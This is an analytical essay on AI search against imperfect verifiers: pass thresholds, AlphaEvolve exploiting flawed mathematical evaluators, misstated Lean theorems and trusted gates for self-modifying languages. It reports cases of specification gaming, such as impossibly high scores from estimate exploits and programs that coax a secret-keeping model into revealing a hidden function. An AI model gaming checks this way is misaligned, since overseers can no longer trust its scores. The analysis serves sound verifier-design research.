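Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers to one problem and picks at random among those that pass. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, τ the chance that a correct answer passes, and f the chance that a wrong answer passes. The chance that an answer passes is s = τp + f(1 − p), and the system returns a correct answer with probability

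(τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are correct, and the second is the chance that at least one answer passes. Only the second depends on N. This matches the example with a million plans, where searching harder didn't change the average value of a random passing plan.

A better generator changes the first factor in more than one way. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the same original and extended tests as Stroebl and colleagues. The share of wrong programs that passed rose steeply with a model's accuracy, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weak models' passing programs are wrong more often, because strong models write so few wrong ones. For example, if a weak model is right on 10 percent of attempts and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass, 12 percent of its passing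 programs are wrong. If a strong model is right on 90 percent of attempts and 31 percent of its wrong programs pass, 3 percent of its passing programs are wrong.

Still, a strong model's mistakes are much harder for a fixed set of tests to catch. This may be partly because strong models fail mainly on problems with subtle requirements or poor tests, and partly because their wrong programs are closer to correct ones. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

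Numerical thresholds showed a similar pattern, with a different cause. Iyengar set a fixed threshold on the scores that each of 19 reward models gave to answers to mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. For 16 of the 19, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90 percent of each Llama model's correct answers passed, this was true of only 9 of the 19. The larger model's answers generally scored higher, whether right or wrong, so the original threshold was more lenient for that model. Designers who keep the same t when they upgrade the suggester may relax their standard without noticing.

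The right threshold also depends on how many attempts the search makes. For 492 real software problems, another language model estimated the probability that each proposed fix was correct. With one attempt per problem, requiring an estimate of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the filter discarded some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

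Adding more verifier votes is a less reliable remedy. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so a majority vote of nine calls did no better than a single call. On a set of science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

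The evidence is mixed on whether a pass mark works better than maximizing. On the mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for a random answer that the judges accepted. On the science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent using a single judge's verdict. The two methods used different scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

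### Fixed thresholds tested on ordinary outputs

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's satisficing to language models by maximizing one quality, such as helpfulness, while requiring others to reach a threshold. To support this approach, it reports how a reward model for harmlessness scored ordinary responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4, whose judgments were used in place of V, rated more than 90 percent of the responses scoring at least −12 as harmless, and the paper concludes that a threshold of −12 is sufficient.

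That conclusion is sound for ordinary responses, but the method then searches for the most helpful response that meets the threshold. If more helpful responses to some requests also tend to be more harmful, harmful responses could make up a tenth of the ordinary responses that pass but a much larger share of those the search returns. The threshold also applies to an expected score, so in principle a very good continuation can compensate for a bad one. Varying the strength of the search would reveal either problem, but the preliminary test didn't do this.

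*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) varies the strictness of the pass mark for programming problems. The weakest verifier accepts every program, three artificial ones reject about 25, 50 and 75 percent of wrong programs, and the strongest requires a program to pass all the available tests. Those tests also define correctness, so the strongest verifier makes no errors, and only the weaker ones can show the effects of an imperfect pass mark.

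In all these pass-mark experiments, the generators were used to solve the problem, and nothing favored a wrong answer that passed. For the strong model in the example above, a random passing program is correct 97 percent of the time. But if the model makes 200 attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one is wrong and passes is 99.8 percent, so a suggester designed to submit a wrong program would nearly always have one that passes.

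## Strong search against proof checkers, test suites and numerical verifiers

Mathematicians who use AI to search for examples and proofs often come across results that pass a check without serving its purpose. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe several cases from their work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system they tried on 67 problems.

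AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator supplied by the researchers scores the new versions, and the high scorers become the starting point for the next round. In most of the experiments, each program searched for the best mathematical object it could find in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

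### Scores that were too good

One of the problems is to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score of a function f is its smallest overlap ∫ f(x)f(x + t) dx over all shifts t from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the integral of |f|. Mathematicians already had a function that scores about 0.37 and had proved that no function scores above 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. Every time, the search eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

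This was the first problem they tried, and they blame the flaw on their inexperience. It was easy to notice because the scores were impossible, but it might have been harder if the search had only needed to beat the record. A search that stopped at the first estimate above 0.37 might have returned a false 0.38, which would have looked like a modest discovery.

A second problem concerns the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given density of connections. The answer is a known curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each of which gives one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, where less was better. But parts of the curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can run below it, through combinations of density and triangle count that no network can have. The search spaced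 its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area came out smaller than the area under the true curve. The researchers again noticed because they knew the best possible answer.

They fixed this by replacing the straight lines with bounds that never run below the true curve, so the new score could understate how good a set of networks was but never overstate it. The search then converged on the right answer. In the terms used earlier, the error X could no longer be positive, so U never exceeded V and searching harder for high U could do no harm.

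The third case concerned Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance. According to *math discovery at scale*, a blog post by Terence Tao, one of the study's authors, the first verifier accepted distances that were equal only within a tolerance. A polygon can pass that test if some of its vertices are so close together that their distances from another vertex hardly differ. The team later used a scoring rule that divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so bunching vertices together no longer helped. With that rule, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance, but none in which every vertex had four.

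Tao's post describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating" such exploits. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and did worse on the remaining eight. Georgiev and colleagues are candid about their failures, but they report exploits as anecdotes, and only the ones they noticed, so we can't calculate how often exploits occurred. In two of the three cases above, they could compare the score with a theorem, which the designers of a road planner would not have.

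AlphaEvolve, like most of the searches in the controlled experiments, had to maximize a score and not just pass a threshold. But these cases show that a search can find errors in a verifier without hostile intent and without anyone telling it where to look.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would find a good tiling for any n × n grid, but they tested its programs only when n was a perfect square. It produced programs that found optimal tilings, with n + 2√n − 3 tiles, for every perfect square n. When the researchers ran one of these programs on all values of n, it performed inconsistently on those that were not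 perfect squares.

Nothing in the process had rewarded good tilings for other sizes, so this was a gap in the tests, not an exploit of them. The program answers the olympiad question correctly, with 2,112 tiles, because 2025 is 45², but someone who wanted to tile a 2,000 × 2,000 grid could not rely on it.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified hidden functions. The program earned 1,000 units for each guess within a small tolerance of the truth. For 10 units, it could ask a simple question of a cheap language model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it. The best programs came to phrase their questions so that the model would quote the function in its reply, which might begin "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". The resulting guesses were correct, so stricter checking would not have caught the problem. The researchers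 wanted the program to be skilled at working out functions, but the score measured only its guesses. They closed the loophole by restricting the model's replies to "yes" and "no".

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A proof checker does not rely on numerical tolerances or sampled tests, but someone still has to state the theorem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, many of them open problems that AI systems try to prove. The collection's maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not match what the mathematicians meant.

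Many of the mistakes are small. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above the polynomial's degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials was trivial to prove. Another definition was meant to cover groups that grow no faster than a polynomial, but it also applied the bound at size zero, where most polynomials of the required form are zero, so only finite groups satisfied it. Verified software can have the same kind of mistake. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

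The maintainers use proof search to find these errors. AI systems regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. These results do not show that most statements are wrong. An audit of 100 statements from outside the open problems found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Of those 14, seven were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. At most two of the weaker statements had a trivial shortcut.

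Selection explains the difference. Suppose 20 of 1,000 open problems are misstated in a way that allows a trivial proof. A system that finds all 20 trivial proofs and can prove 1 percent of the other problems will produce about 30 proofs, and two thirds of them will be of misstated theorems. If it can prove 30 percent of the others, it will produce about 314 proofs, and only 6 percent will be of misstated theorems. So a stronger prover can make a pass more trustworthy, provided that it attempts every problem and doesn't favor flawed ones. A suggester that is allowed to choose which theorems to prove could submit only the 20 misstated ones.

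*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a formalization that passed Lean's checks but did not fully match the paper's main theorem. On July 31, its author asked the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to formalize the paper in Lean. On August 1, the work exposed gaps in the original arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. A comparison with the manuscript on August 9 then showed that the Lean version proved two branches of the main theorem only by adding hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean accepted these proofs because a theorem with extra hypotheses is still valid.

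Sometimes the informal problem is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle proved one version of a vaguely worded question in January 2026. It wasn't clear at first whether Erdős had meant that version, but the paper lists the problem's current status as fully resolved.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. The Xena Project, a formal mathematics blog quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, so a reader who assumed that Lean had checked that theorem would have been wrong. One of those papers concerns Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper rather than the conjecture itself, and OpenAI had never said otherwise.

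### Proofs of the right theorem

A very strong search is harmless when the formal statement is what people want proved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once, and that work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI took the formal statement from an outside source, *Formal Conjectures*, and changed only details such as notation and file references. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

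The official problem has four alternatives, and proving any one of them would settle it. Two say that fluids always stay smooth and two say that they can break down, and OpenAI assigned each pair to separate groups of agents. The proof establishes the two breakdown alternatives, which allow a smooth external force. That solves the prize problem as stated, but it doesn't show what happens without a force. A mathematician who cares only about unforced fluids would still want more, though anyone who reads the official wording can see in advance that a solution might not cover that case.

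Lean has also confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, using statements added to the collection before the results appeared. A proof can still solve the intended problem when the formal statement is flawed. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 at first contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the proof also covered the intended problem.

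*LeanMarathon* (2026) shows how little people have to read in such cases. The system keeps its target statements in a separate file from the prover's work. It formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers in about 27,000 lines of Lean. A reader who wants to know whether the theorems are true has to check only the statements and the definitions they use, because the kernel checks the rest.

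AlphaEvolve also found 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, which researchers had failed to find in months of trying. A computer can check every triple exactly, so it doesn't matter how strange the arrangement looks. In another overlap problem, the best function was highly irregular, with 50,000 steps, and improved a known bound from 0.889 to 0.961. Irregular functions had ruined the first overlap problem because the evaluator misjudged them. The search can't exploit irregularity here because the integrals of a function made of equal steps reduce to finite sums.

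### Why an unusual proof does no harm

If people want to know whether a theorem is true, any valid proof settles the question, whether it is elegant or bizarre. V is therefore the same for every proof that passes, however the search selects among them. Road plans are different, since two plans that provably resurface 20 kilometres may be worth very different amounts. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a related point about language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, which is that a narrow check gives the same score to very different behaviour, and training then favours whichever behaviour passes with the least effort. A narrow check is safe if nobody cares about the differences it ignores.

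Whether passing a proof checker is enough depends on what people want from the proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. They distinguish between producing some formal proof of a correctly stated theorem and faithfully translating a whole text, and show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This result concerns arbitrary texts, so a mathematician can still check one short statement, but it is a good reason not to treat a successful Lean check as a review of the written argument.

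*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case where a mismatch between a draft proof and the formal proof helped. ChatGPT drafted a proof that relied on a map never sending two inputs to the same output. Aristotle then produced a formal proof of the result in Lean. The paper's authors noticed only afterwards that the map in the draft could send two inputs to the same output. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that it used a different map, which worked, so they adopted it.

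People also want proofs to explain something. The AI-generated drafts of the equidistribution paper tended to give correct arguments whose structure the reader had to reconstruct, so its author tried to make the paper readable. By that standard, valid proofs differ in value, and a search that returns the first one it finds may return a poor one.

In the most convincing of the favourable cases, people had written and reviewed the statement before the search began, and the searcher could not alter it. If OpenAI's agents had written both the theorem and the proof, the kernel's check would have been equally valid, but mathematicians would have learned much less from it.

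### A gate for programs that rewrite their language

The working system closest to the suggester-verifier design comes from programming languages. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), an invited paper at the logic conference LICS, considers languages in which a running program can change how the computer interprets it. Such languages are flexible but very hard to reason about, because a line of code may mean something different after the next change.

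Amin's remedy has three parts: the system to be changed, an untrusted proposer, and a small trusted gate. The proposer may be a person, a language model or a search procedure. In the main example, the proposer suggests a new rule for how a program applies one thing to others, and supplies a Lean proof that the rule is a conservative extension, meaning that everything the old rules could evaluate still gives the same result. If the kernel accepts the proof, the change takes effect.

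In this language, (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) applies the number 2 as a function, which ordinarily makes no sense. The gate accepts a rule that treats such expressions as multiplication, so (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result, because there is no proof that the rule is a conservative extension.

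This protects existing behaviour more strongly than the tiling-agent criterion, which guarantees only that a new action's formal score is at least as high as the fallback's. A road planner under Amin's policy would have to keep the engineers' schedule in every month that had one, so it couldn't trade the hospital road for extra kilometres in those months.

The gate does not check whether the new behaviour is any good. A rule that added the numbers, so that (2 3 4) gave 9, would be just as conservative as multiplication. Either rule could also hide mistakes, since a misplaced bracket that used to stop a program might now produce a number. In months for which the engineers had no schedule, the road planner could do anything. The policy is also too strict for some purposes. If the old rules gave a wrong result, the gate would reject a correction because it would change that result.

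The gate itself can change. Each level of the system has a level above it that holds the policy for admitting changes, and a program can submit a new policy through the gate one level up. The protection at the bottom level therefore depends on what the higher gates require. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate are inherently incompatible.

The theorem in Amin's example also needs no model of anything outside the computer, because the language's own rules determine what each program returns. A planner acting in the world would lack this advantage. None of the searches described here had to prove a theorem about expected utility in the world.
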